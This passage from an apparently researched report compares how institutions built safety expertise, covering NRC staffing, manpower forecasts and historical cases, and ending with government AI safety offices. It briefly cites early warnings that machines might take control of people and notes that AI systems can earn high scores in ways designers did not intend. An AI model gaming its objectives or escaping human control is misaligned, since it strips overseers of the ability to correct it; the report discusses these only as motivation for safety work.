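The NRC was growing again when Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in June 2024. The Act cut fees for companies applying to build advanced reactors, told the agency to work more efficiently, and gave it special powers to hire and pay specialists. In May 2025 President Trump signed several orders meant to expand nuclear power. One of them, Executive Order 14300, requires the NRC to rewrite its regulations. It also limits reviews of new reactors to 18 months and of licence renewals to 12, according to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026).

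Meanwhile the staff were leaving, and a federal hiring freeze kept the agency from replacing most of them.

| Financial year | Left | Joined | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 253 | 209 | −44 |
| 2023 | 198 | 280 | +82 |
| 2024 | 211 | 279 | +68 |
| 2025 | 335 | 105 | −230 |
| 2026 (projected) | 346 | 186 | −160 |

Resignations from the NRC rose from 30 in 2024 to 127 in 2025, and retirements rose from 124 to 179. The agency partly blames competition from private companies. It recruits well at entry level and invests heavily in training, but struggles to keep staff when they are most valuable to other employers.

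The NRC had 2,477 employees in June 2026, 16 percent fewer than two years before, according to a GAO report from that year. Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an opinion article that defends the smaller agency, cites the report and notes that the NRC dismissed only four people, that by the spring it was again hiring more people than it was losing, and that most of the officials and outsiders GAO interviewed were not worried about safety or delays.

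Some NRC commissioners were concerned about staff losses. Bloomberg Law's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026) reports that one of them, Bradley Crowell, told senators in May 2026 that the agency had lost 510 people in 16 months and gained 59. In FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*, he says that those who left were the most senior and experienced, and that they will "be replaced by interns and fellows."

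The NRC's budget request for 2027 is hard to reconcile with the agency's own assessment of what it needs. In the request, the NRC plans for seven reviews of construction permits for advanced reactors and early discussions with 13 more prospective applicants. It expresses "strong confidence" that it will have to attract more technical staff, and lists mechanical engineers, risk analysts, health physicists and inspectors among its critical needs. Yet it asks for 196 fewer posts than in 2026, counting the inspector general's office, and no money for a university programme that received $12.4 million that year. By April 2026 the NRC had not used the Act's special hiring powers, because it expected a reorganisation and greater efficiency to make them unnecessary.

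Its chairman, Ho Nieh, is relying mainly on new procedures:

- Applicants may reuse test data from reactor projects run by the Energy and Defense Departments, under a rule described in FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.
- Contested licensing hearings will have strict deadlines from December 2026, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).
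- The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the successor to Edward Teller's committee, will concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. It will lose its regular reviews of the NRC's safety research, unless significant objections stop the rule before it takes effect in February 2027 (The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) has the details).

In September 2026 the NRC approved construction of the first BWRX-300 small reactor in the United States after a 14-month review, four months ahead of schedule. This is one approval, and it shows only that the review was fast, though Nieh's supporters see it as proof that fewer people can do the work. Crowell had already argued, in EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*, that the agency was meeting its deadlines because it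 was handling roughly one application at a time, and that reviewing several different designs at once would be much harder. GAO considers it too soon to judge, which seems right, since the seven reviews planned for 2027 will be a better test.

### Was the expansion a mistake?

The NRC's decision to hire in 2006 was reasonable. It expected its first application within about a year, it had written evidence from the applicants, and most of the applications did come. It also faced many retirements, so it needed many of those recruits anyway.

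Keeping 400 surplus reviewer posts as a reserve from 2010 to 2024 would have cost about $1.3 billion, at the roughly $230,000 a post implied by several items in the NRC's 2027 budget request. The agency was losing 4 to 5 percent of its staff a year in the early 2010s, so roughly half of the original reviewers would have left by 2024 anyway. Many of the reactors now being proposed also use coolants other than water, so reviewing them takes partly different expertise. A smaller core of experienced reviewers, with steady support for university training, would have been a better reserve and cost much less.

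The losses since 2025 are harder to defend than the cuts after 2014, because by 2025 anyone could see the work coming without a long-range forecast. The earlier over-forecast also did some harm. When Nieh explained to the House in April 2026 why the NRC was changing its methods instead of simply hiring, he pointed to the people it had hired for the last expected wave of work.

### The five dates

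| | Expansion of the 2000s | Return of demand |
|---|---|---|
| First documented recognition | By 2006, in the NRC's staffing estimates | June 2024, by Congress in the ADVANCE Act |
| First specialist post or body | By September 2007, the Office of New Reactors | Existing staff |
| Capacity matches workload | About 2010, just before interest faded | Unclear in late 2026 |
| Trigger | The 2005 Act and the letters of intent | The ADVANCE Act and the orders of May 2025 |
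| Later decline | From 2011 | 2025, while the expected workload was rising |

### The science foundation's missing graduates

The NRC at least had evidence of demand. A policy office at the National Science Foundation had not estimated demand when it projected, in the late 1980s, a shortfall of about 675,000 scientists and engineers over roughly two decades.

The office started with the number of 22-year-olds, which was due to fall by about a quarter between the early 1980s and the mid-1990s. It assumed that a roughly constant share of them would earn degrees in natural science or engineering. It then compared each year's expected degrees with the average for the mid-1980s and added up the differences. To use invented numbers, if 5 percent of 4 million 22-year-olds earn such degrees, there are 200,000 graduates. If the age group shrinks to 3.2 million, there are 160,000, and the office would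 count a shortfall of 40,000 for that year.

The word "shortfall" therefore meant only that there would be fewer graduates than before, whether or not there would be enough for employers. The foundation's leaders nevertheless cited the projection when they argued for more spending on science and education, and newspapers reported it as a coming shortage.

Then the Cold War ended, defence spending fell, the economy went into recession, and scientists arrived from the former Soviet Union and China. Many new PhDs in physics and mathematics could not find permanent jobs. In April 1992 a House subcommittee chaired by Howard Wolpe held a hearing on the projection. The subcommittee heard that specialists, including some inside the foundation, had objected to the method, and that the figure had spread widely through drafts that had not gone through normal outside review.

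A student who believed the projection and began a doctorate in 1988 would have finished in the middle of this slump. The foundation lost some credibility, but the students suffered most of the harm. Forecasters deserve extra scepticism when they benefit from predicting a shortage and lose little if it does not occur. This applies to regulators and professional associations as well as science agencies.

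### How a shortage becomes a glut

Better data on demand would have helped the foundation only up to a point. Demand for specialists depends on budgets, laws and prices that can change in a year, but training them takes several years. The economist Richard Freeman described one result of this lag in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976). When engineers are scarce, salaries rise and more students enrol. They graduate about four years later, salaries drop, enrolment falls, and the next shortage begins.

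Suppose a field is in balance when 100 people graduate each year and start on $80,000. Every 10 graduates fewer than that raise the starting salary by $5,000, and every extra $5,000 attracts 8 more students, who graduate four years later. The same rules apply in reverse when there are too many graduates. If only 50 people graduate in the first year, the field swings like this:

| Year | Graduates | Starting salary |
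|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | $105,000 |
| 4 | 140 | $60,000 |
| 8 | 68 | $96,000 |
| 12 | 126 | $67,000 |

The swings shrink here because students respond fairly weakly to salaries. If each $5,000 attracted 12 students instead of 8, the swings would grow. A well-publicised forecast of a shortage can attract students as a high salary does, and the shortage becomes less likely as more people act on the forecast.

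The model's weak point is its assumption that students look only at current salaries. Jaewoo Ryoo and Sherwin Rosen, in *The Engineering Labor Market* (2004), found that engineering students seemed to consider their future prospects, which would dampen the cycle. But even students who did so could hardly have predicted the end of the Cold War.

The cobweb model applies less directly to a regulator's own hiring, because federal pay scales respond slowly to scarcity, but budgets can produce a similar cycle. The NRC added staff in response to the interest of 2005 and 2006, and its workforce peaked in 2010, about a year before that interest was clearly fading.

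### The record of manpower forecasts

Most reviews of such forecasts have been critical. Bashir Ahamad and Mark Blaug collected case studies from several countries in *The Practice of Manpower Forecasting* (1973) and found that large errors were common, especially over longer periods. Many forecasters had assumed that a given amount of output would always need about the same number of workers of each kind. In 2000, a National Research Council report on forecasting supply and demand for scientists with doctorates advised the National Science Foundation to support better data and methods rather than issue official forecasts.

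Mistaken forecasts of a surplus can be just as harmful as mistaken forecasts of a shortage, because institutions that believe them may train too few people. In 1980 a US government advisory committee predicted that the country would have about 145,000 more physicians than it needed by 2000. Medical schools held their enrolment roughly steady for the next two decades, and by the mid-2000s official advisers were warning of a shortage.

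### When waiting is sensible

This record weakens the claim that institutions predictably fail to foresee the experts they will need. Some officials who ignored warnings may have been right to do so, because such warnings are often wrong. Waiting makes most sense when the need is only a forecast, when training is short or people can be brought in from a neighbouring field, and when the institution can delay the dangerous activity until it is ready.

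Uncertainty about future demand is a much weaker excuse when the need already exists. The control rooms that human factors specialists criticised in the 1970s were already operating, and the Atomic Energy Commission had already received the applications that overwhelmed its reviewers. The NRC's losses in 2025 are closer to these cases than to the uncertain decision it faced in 2006.

It is also usually easier to predict what kind of expert an institution will need than how many. The NRC knew in 2006 that new reactors would require reviewers, but it overestimated how much reviewing and inspection would follow. An institution in that position can train a few people early, prepare to hire more, and wait for firmer evidence than a letter of intent before hiring hundreds.

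## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table below divides the seven histories into thirteen attempts to provide specialists, because some agencies did one job well and another badly. The AEC's review of reactor designs has two rows because it coped with the first applications but fell behind when orders surged. Where a row has two recognition dates, the first is when somebody described the problem, and the second is when somebody came closer to specifying the expertise or the remedy.

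| Case | Recognition | First post or body | Capacity matched the work | Trigger | Later decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation protection, Manhattan Project | Spring 1942 | Summer 1942 | Late 1943 to mid-1944 | Plan to build a reactor | None by 1966 |
| Reactor review, first applications | June 1947 | June 1947 | About 1956 | AEC's own reactors; 1954 Act | 1966, relative to caseload |
| Reactor review, surge in orders | 1966 | Existing staff | Not by 1971 | Orders from 1966 | Growth nearly stopped in 1968 |
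| Emergency cooling experiments | Autumn 1966 | 1967 | Not by end of 1974 | Failed tests, 1970 | 1968 |
| Human factors | 1972; 1976 | April 1980 | Not clearly reached | Three Mile Island, 1979 | 1985 |
| Nuclear regulation, Japan | Mid-1990s | January 2001 | 2014 for review, 2020 for inspection | Fukushima, 2011 | Under way by 2026 |
| Nuclear regulation, Emirates | April 2008 | September 2009 | July 2012 | Plan to build reactors | None by early 2025 |
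| Safety of recombinant DNA | 1973 | February 1975 | 1976 to 1978 | Boyer's method, 1973 | Late 1990s, as the hazard proved small |
| Misuse of biology | 1975; 2003 | 2004 | Not by late 2025 | Mousepox paper and anthrax letters, 2001 | 2025 |
| Computer security | 1967; 1970 | January 1981 | Not clearly reached | Morris worm, 1988 | 2025 |
| Quantum-resistant standards | 1994; 2015 | December 2016 | August 2024 | Shor's proof, 1994 | None by 2025 |
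| NRC, expansion of the 2000s | 2006 | 2007 | About 2010 | 2005 Act and letters of intent | From 2011 |
| NRC, return of demand | June 2024 | Existing staff | Unclear in late 2026 | ADVANCE Act; orders of May 2025 | 2025 |

### How long each step took

| Case | Recognition to first post | Recognition to capacity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation protection | A few months | 1.5 to 2 years | In time for everyday work |
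| Reactor review, first applications | None | 9 years, or 1 from the decision to hire full-time staff | In time |
| Reactor review, surge | None | More than 5 years | Seen, not built |
| Emergency cooling | About 1 year | More than 8 years | Seen, not built |
| Human factors | 8 years, or 4 from 1976 | More than 13 years | Seen, not built; later partly built, then lost |
| Japan | About 6 years | About 19 years for review, 25 for inspection | Seen, not built before the accident |
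| Emirates | 1.4 years | 4.3 years | In time |
| Recombinant DNA | Under 2 years | 3 to 5 years | In time |
| Misuse of biology | 29 years, or about 1 from 2003 | More than 50 years, or 22 from 2003 | Seen only by specialists; later seen, not built |
| Computer security | Nearly 14 years, or 11 from 1970 | More than 50 years | Seen, not built; staff later lost |
| Quantum-resistant standards | 22 years, or 1.3 from 2015 | 30 years, or 9 from 2015 | In time |
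| NRC, 2000s | About 1 year | About 4 years | Over-forecast |
| NRC, return of demand | None | More than 2 years | Built, then lost |

Five of the attempts came in time, one overestimated the need, and seven were late or lost earlier progress. In six of those seven, an institution saw the need at some point but did not build the capacity to meet it.

Someone saw the need for safety expertise in all thirteen cases. This is partly an artefact, because a need that nobody wrote down has no recognition date and is unlikely to attract a historian. The first radium dial painters did not know they were in danger, which shows that such cases exist. When people in these thirteen cases failed to foresee something, it was usually how much expertise they would need. The AEC's surge in reactor orders is the clearest example.

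Institutions spent most of the long intervals deciding whether to act. Once something forced a decision, they could open an office quickly. One opened about two weeks after the Morris worm, another 13 months after Three Mile Island and a third 18 months after Fukushima. Competence took longer to develop, about nine years after Fukushima in the case of Japanese inspection.

The total time taken to prepare is a poor guide to success. Cryptographers took 30 years to get from Shor's proof to a published standard and were still early, because nobody had built a quantum computer capable of breaking existing encryption. The NRC assembled reviewers in only four years but then had too little work for them.

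An accident, an attack or a failed test came before serious action in five of the seven late cases and in none of the five timely ones. This pattern is partly true by definition, because an institution that is ready before any harm occurs cannot have been prompted by an accident. A more informative pattern is that the timely institutions all reacted to something that gave them a concrete task, such as a reactor they intended to build or a proof that particular codes would fail.

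### Seven explanations

A useful explanation for late expertise has to distinguish the cases where expertise came late from those where it came in time. If a supposed cause was present in both, it cannot be enough by itself to explain the delay. This comparison matters because several explanations sound convincing when only one case is considered.

| Explanation | Late or lost cases it fits | Late or lost cases it does not fit | Timely cases with the same feature |
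|---|---|---|---|
| No visible precedent of harm | Emergency cooling, human factors, misuse of biology before 2001 | Reactor review in the surge, Japan, computer security, NRC since 2024 | First reactor review, recombinant DNA, quantum standards |
| Those at risk were not those deciding | Reactor review in the surge, emergency cooling, human factors, Japan, misuse of biology, NRC since 2024 | Computer security | First reactor review, Emirates |
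| The promoter also regulated | Reactor review in the surge, emergency cooling, Japan, misuse of biology | Human factors after 1974, computer security, NRC since 2024 | Radiation protection, first reactor review, recombinant DNA |
| Old practice seemed to carry over | Human factors, emergency cooling | The other five | Radiation protection |
| No office owned the task | Human factors, misuse of biology, computer security | Reactor review in the surge, emergency cooling, Japan, NRC since 2024 | None |
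| Specialists were scarce and wanted elsewhere | NRC since 2024, Japan in the 2020s | Human factors, computer security in 1988 | First reactor review, Emirates |
| Forecasts were unreliable | Reactor review in the surge, Japan's tsunami defences | Emergency cooling from 1967, human factors, computer security, NRC since 2024 | Quantum standards |

Three of the five timely institutions acted without a precedent, although the lack of one is a natural excuse for doing nothing. Visible harm does not reliably lead to a relevant change of policy. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list of events that changed technology policy, includes Covid-19, which may or may not have come from a laboratory. The pandemic had killed millions, but by the end of 2023 the possibility of a laboratory origin had prompted some efforts to ban risky virus research but no significant change of policy. Mad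 cow disease had nothing to do with genetic modification, yet in the years after it spread to people, opposition to genetically modified organisms rose by double digits in many European countries. The list is rough, and its compilers read some of the sources only in part, but it suggests that a disaster may push policy in a direction that has little to do with the hazard.

**Personal risk** made people act faster in two cases: Compton's physicists and the molecular biologists both faced hazards in their own laboratories. But institutions can apparently neglect a risk to themselves about as easily as a risk to strangers. The Defense Department took almost eleven years to open a computer security evaluation centre, even though its own secrets were in danger. TEPCO also had a great deal to lose at Fukushima.

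Surprisingly, in three of the five timely cases, the body promoting the technology also arranged the safety work. A promoter has reason to do this, since it needs some safety expertise to get started and an early disaster could end its programme. Problems arose later, when safety began to require more time and money, as it did with emergency cooling and Japan's tsunami defences. Combining promotion and regulation therefore better explains why safety capacity stopped growing than why nobody started building it. It does not explain why the NRC, which was independent from 1975, still did almost nothing about human factors until the accident.

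Trust in **old practice** explains the coal-plant habits in reactor control rooms and, less directly, the AEC's continued reliance on containment buildings as reactors grew. Stafford Warren similarly assumed that old practice would be enough in the Manhattan Project, but his assumption did less damage, perhaps because Compton had already hired people who knew it was wrong.

The clearest difference between the timely and late cases is whether an institution was responsible for the work. Every timely case had an institution that was plainly responsible, while in three of the late ones nobody had the job for years. This comparison is partly circular, because setting up an office is part of building capacity, and an institution that does so will look responsible afterwards. NIST is the example least affected by this problem, since Congress made it responsible for computer security standards seven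 years before Shor's proof. But having a responsible institution is evidently not enough. The AEC was responsible for reactor review throughout the surge, and the NRC is responsible for it now. In the emergency cooling case, the wrong people were in charge of the research, because the regulators who needed the results did not control it.

**Scarcity** of specialists mostly explains why regulators struggle to keep or replace experienced staff, as the NRC and its Japanese counterpart do now. It does not explain well why institutions failed to start building expertise, because the specialists needed for human factors and for the first computer emergency team already existed.

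Bad forecasts explain the surge and the over-forecast of the 2000s, but they don't explain why several institutions responded late to a need they already faced. NIST responded in time without a reliable forecast.

The size of the job may also matter. Radiation protection, the first reactor reviews and the quantum standards needed only small teams, while securing the US government's computers takes tens of thousands of people. But size does not explain every case. Institutions neglected human factors and biosecurity even though both were small jobs, and the Emirati regulator was a larger one, with about 250 staff. Size and ownership together fit every case except emergency cooling, which needed an expensive test reactor. This is weak evidence, because with thirteen cases and eight explanations some pair will nearly always fit, and nobody proposed this pair before looking at the results.

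### How far to trust the comparison

Eleven of the thirteen cases are American, nine are nuclear, and six involve the AEC or its successor. These six are hardly independent, because the successor inherited the AEC's staff and habits. The cases don't include aviation, medicines or chemical plants, which all have long safety records.

The report also covers only cases that somebody documented, so five timely cases out of thirteen is not a success rate. Hindsight biases the classifications too. For example, human factors could be classed as a need that only specialists saw, because the warnings came from staff and contractors, and the agency's leaders may never have taken them in. The dates when capacity matched the work are also judgements, but moving most of them by a year or two would change few results.

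### Do voters reward prevention?

Researchers can use larger datasets to test one part of the story, namely why politicians so often decline to pay for a need they have been told about. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combined records of federal disaster spending, storm and flood damage, and votes in the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, for almost all of the country's roughly 3,100 counties.

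They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. They then compared each county with itself over time, after adjusting for nationwide shifts in each election. This removes the effect of lasting differences between counties, such as a coastal county's greater exposure to hurricanes.

Counties that received more relief gave more votes to the president's party. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, in 2008 prices.

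Yet preparedness appeared to be a bargain. A 1 percent increase over two election cycles went with about 0.105 percent less damage in the next. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so the saving was about $49.4 million for an extra $6.7 million, or

$49.4 million ÷ $6.7 million ≈ $7.37 for each dollar spent.

A levee lasts longer than one election cycle, so Healy and Malhotra added the savings from later cycles. They discounted all the savings, including the first cycle's, by about a third per cycle for interest and wear, which gave a total of about $15.

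That total is much less certain than it looks. Given the study's margin of error, the single-cycle saving could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13. The estimate is also an average, and the next dollar would probably save less because governments tend to pay for the most urgent projects first.

The study also tested why voters behave this way. They rewarded payments to individuals but not relief that helped everyone, such as clearing debris. A safety reviewer's salary also pays for a benefit that everyone shares. Short memories alone do not explain the voters' behavior, since spending in the year before an election worked about as well as spending over three years. But voters' interest in prevention may fade after a disaster. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 percent of New Orleans residents put repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding.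 By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two questions differ, which exaggerates the fall. The NRC's managers similarly lost interest in human factors research about six years after Three Mile Island.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters do not care about prevention. They object that the earlier study measured votes without asking people what they wanted. In their own surveys, 69 percent preferred prevention and 20 percent preferred relief, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026). A majority still supported more spending on prevention when it meant a sacrifice such as higher taxes. People can be more generous in a survey than in a voting booth, but Gilens and colleagues also found that ballot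 measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as other ballot measures.

Both studies could be right. Voters may want prevention but fail to reward it because they seldom hear about it, whereas relief gets news coverage. A politician who cares only about the next election would neglect prevention whether voters were indifferent to it or unaware of it, but publicity could help if they were unaware. Limited evidence suggests that it does. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants for visible local preparations. According to Healy and Malhotra, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 percentage points better in those counties between 1996 and 2000 than elsewhere, though other differences between the counties might explain the gap.

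This evidence is only indirectly relevant to regulators. Hardly any of the decisions in the thirteen cases came before voters. Electoral incentives might explain why presidents and legislators cared so little about such posts, but not why an agency failed to spend a small sum it already had.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Even a well-motivated government might struggle, for a different reason that the British scholar David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, people have built factories, careers and habits around the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

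Control rooms show how a technology becomes harder to change once it is in use. In the early 1960s a utility could have rearranged a panel by changing a drawing, but by 1977 it would have had to alter a working plant and retrain its operators. The idea that needs are hard to foresee early on fits the cases less well, because people usually foresaw what kind of expert they would need.

A government also risks less by training specialists too early than by limiting a technology too early. Early limits may lose the technology's benefits, but training twenty reviewers too early loses only some money and their time, and most of them can find other work. The dilemma is therefore a better argument against early rules than against a small early staff. This is close to Collingridge's own advice. Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that people often cite the dilemma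 without his remedies, which included keeping several technical options open and choosing technologies that tolerate mistakes.

The dilemma is also milder for some hazards than for others. The law article *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of experience and concludes that a new technology is fairly easy to manage if it does harm in a familiar way. Newly discovered kinds of harm cause long disputes, as when chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans were found to be damaging the ozone layer. The speed of the Manhattan Project fits this conclusion, because radiation injuries were already known even though the reactors were new.

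*Social Control of Technological Risks* also counts civilian nuclear power as a success, because it has killed few people compared with coal. This is compatible with the failures in the table, because back-up systems and containment can keep plants fairly safe for years while the regulator is short of experts. The article is more hesitant about potentially catastrophic research. It considers early genetic engineering well managed, partly because funding agencies could stop the work, but says nobody can rule out luck.

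### The search for early action

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for cases where people acted on a danger long before it arrived. For its *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), Rick Korzekwa spent about 30 minutes on each of 20 possible cases, ranging from the year 2000 computer problem to Switzerland's mountain fortifications. He scored 19 of them from 0 to 10 on seven criteria, but could not find enough information to score the other, the 2006 conference on quantum-resistant cryptography.

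| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| How many years ahead people acted | 20 |
| How little feedback they had while working on a solution | 10 |
| How complex a prediction the solution required | 5 |
| How new the threat was | 3 |
| How severe it was | 2 |
| How little other scientists were concerned | 2 |
| How specific the solution was to this threat | 2 |

The average score was 5.6. No lead scored above the 7.24 that Korzekwa gave, for comparison, to the physicist Leo Szilard, whom the group had already studied in depth.

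Szilard filed a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, more than four years before anyone discovered fission. His amendments that summer described a critical mass and the possibility of an explosion. According to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks*, he asked the British War Office to keep the patent secret, but it refused. The Admiralty accepted the patent in February 1936, after he warned that the process could lead to bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones.

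In 1939 and 1940, Leo Szilard persuaded many leading physicists and journal editors to hold back papers on fission so that the research would not help Germany. He also worked with Albert Einstein on the 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb and suggesting that the United States pursue one. The first bomb exploded eleven years after Szilard filed his patent on the nuclear chain reaction.

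Unlike most of the people in the thirteen cases, Szilard foresaw a danger and found officials who would act on it. But he was trying to keep a secret and win a race, not to create a body of safety specialists. The War Office's refusal also shows that the first office to receive a correct warning may reject it.

The survey's ratings are highly subjective, as AI Impacts acknowledges. On average, Korzekwa's high estimate for a case was 80 percent above his low one, and for more than half of the cases the high estimate exceeded Szilard's score. Half an hour also leaves room for mistakes. The top-scoring lead, at 7.11, was Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning that careless use of penicillin would breed resistant bacteria. The survey dates the first documented resistance to more than twenty years after his warning, but doctors had reported resistant staphylococci by 1942. Since the number of years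 ahead makes up almost half the total weight, correcting the date would lower the score considerably.

A low score also does not mean that an effort failed, because people who prepare for a familiar danger and can test their work as they go will score low but may well succeed. Most of the leads were of this kind. Even the Swiss could learn from other countries' wars which weapons and tactics worked. The survey also includes Fukushima and a project on quantum-resistant cryptography, so it is not fully independent of the thirteen cases.

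Korzekwa's search shows that clear examples of very early action are hard to find in 10 to 20 hours. It cannot show whether few people attempt such action or many attempt it and fail. He found his leads through the internet, colleagues and a bounty, all of which are more likely to turn up efforts that somebody remembers.

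## AI safety expertise: what was foreseen, what exists and what will be needed

People warned about the dangers of AI long before anyone asked for specialists to deal with them. In a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, the mathematician Alan Turing said that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip people, and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control systems, wrote in *Science* in 1960 that people had better be quite sure of a machine's purpose if they could not interfere once it was running. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described a machine that could design better machines than itself. He thought it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

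All three men warned of a danger, but none said what kind of expert anyone should train. That would have been hard to say in 1965, when there were no dangerous AI systems for safety specialists to examine.

### From warnings to job descriptions

The first detailed lists of AI safety work came about fifty years after Good's paper. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) divided the work into checking that a system meets its specification, checking that the specification is right, protecting the system from attackers, and keeping it under human control. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five research problems, one of which is that systems can earn a high score in ways their designers did not intend.

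The date could arguably be set earlier, because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, under an earlier name, had been looking for researchers on the subject since the 2000s. But hardly anyone outside its circle took up the idea, and its work concerned machines that nobody knew how to build.

In October 2016 the White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* called for a mature field of AI safety engineering. It also advised federal agencies to bring in senior technical experts and to exchange staff with other organisations. The government had thus recognised a need for AI safety expertise, although mostly for products such as driverless cars.

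Two later papers came closer to describing the jobs that governments and companies are now trying to fill. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage and colleagues, 2020) proposed a task force on how to conduct and fund outside audits of AI systems. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) argued that governments should build their own capacity to measure what AI systems can do. The United Kingdom funded such a body in April 2023, in response to the sudden improvement in language models after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 rather than to an accident.

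### Three government offices

The UK body began as a taskforce with £100 million, became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and changed its name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent not familiar faces* reports that in less than three months it recruited people with more than 50 years' combined experience at leading AI companies. By 2025 it reported having more than 100 technical staff. Its parent department, DSIT, reports that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. DSIT also calls it the world's leading government capability of its kind, which is not an independent assessment, although the institute has few competitors.

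The US government announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in NIST, the standards agency that ran the competition for quantum-resistant cryptography. In 2025 the Commerce Secretary renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and described it as industry's main point of contact for testing (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

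The centre lost two directors between April and July 2026. The government fired the first within days of hiring him in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's, which implies roughly $80 million for the UK institute. A post at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) costs about $230,000, and at that rate $10 million would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computers.

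Many politicians want the centre to have more funding. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* shows a request to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 financial year. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. His bill to give the centre a basis in law passed a House committee in June 2026 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). In March, Smith (2026) reported in *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* that the centre was also inviting outside experts to register their interest in working there.

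Even with enough money and staff, the centre might not be free to use its expertise. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office, sent to two White House officials in June, asks about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its test results. By November it had stopped publishing them. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Supporters of the move think it could bring the centre influence and perhaps money. Critics fear that officials will soften the centre's findings to please the industry, and outsiders can hardly check whether they do while the findings stay secret.

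The European Union's AI Office has a much firmer legal basis. The European Commission set it up in January 2024, and it enforces the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, for the most capable general-purpose models. But more than 100 days in, it had neither a head of its safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser. The Commission had said that the office would have more than 140 staff when it began work in June 2024, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that about a year later it had just over 125 staff and well over 100 legal responsibilities.

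The European Commission's AI Office passed 140 staff only in 2026, about two years late. A Commission vice-president says that more than 40 of them work in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

The Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began in August 2026. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two units that do most of this work had 71 people between them at that point, and that the Commission expected to add about 40 posts during 2027. On that plan, more than a third of the eventual staff will arrive after they were first needed. The terms offered to recruits are also rather weak. A call for applications by the European Commission (2026) advertises one-year contracts in Brussels, which it can extend to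 at most six years. An engineer who joined on those terms in 2024 would have to leave or find another kind of post by 2030, when the office had most to gain from keeping her.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre, now CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | April 2023, as a taskforce | November 2023 | January 2024 |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | – | More than 140 in 2026, over 40 of them in the safety unit |
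| Budget per year | About $80 million | $10 million to $11 million | – |
| Main difficulty | No power to make companies submit models | Loss of leaders; stopped publishing | Slow hiring; short contracts |

### How many people work on AI safety?

An organisation-by-organisation count gives about 1,100 full-time equivalents working on AI safety in 2025, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, law and similar subjects. The same method gave about 400 in 2022, so the field grew by roughly 40 percent a year. Extrapolating at that rate gives about 1,500 in late 2026.

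These totals depend heavily on who counts as a safety researcher. Only some definitions include an engineer who stops a chatbot from leaking private data, or a mathematician who studies idealised agents. The totals are also a poor guide to how many people could do a particular job. Most of the 600 do research, and a good researcher may never have audited a company or tried to contain a hostile program in a test environment.

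### Tests that escaped and tests that ran out

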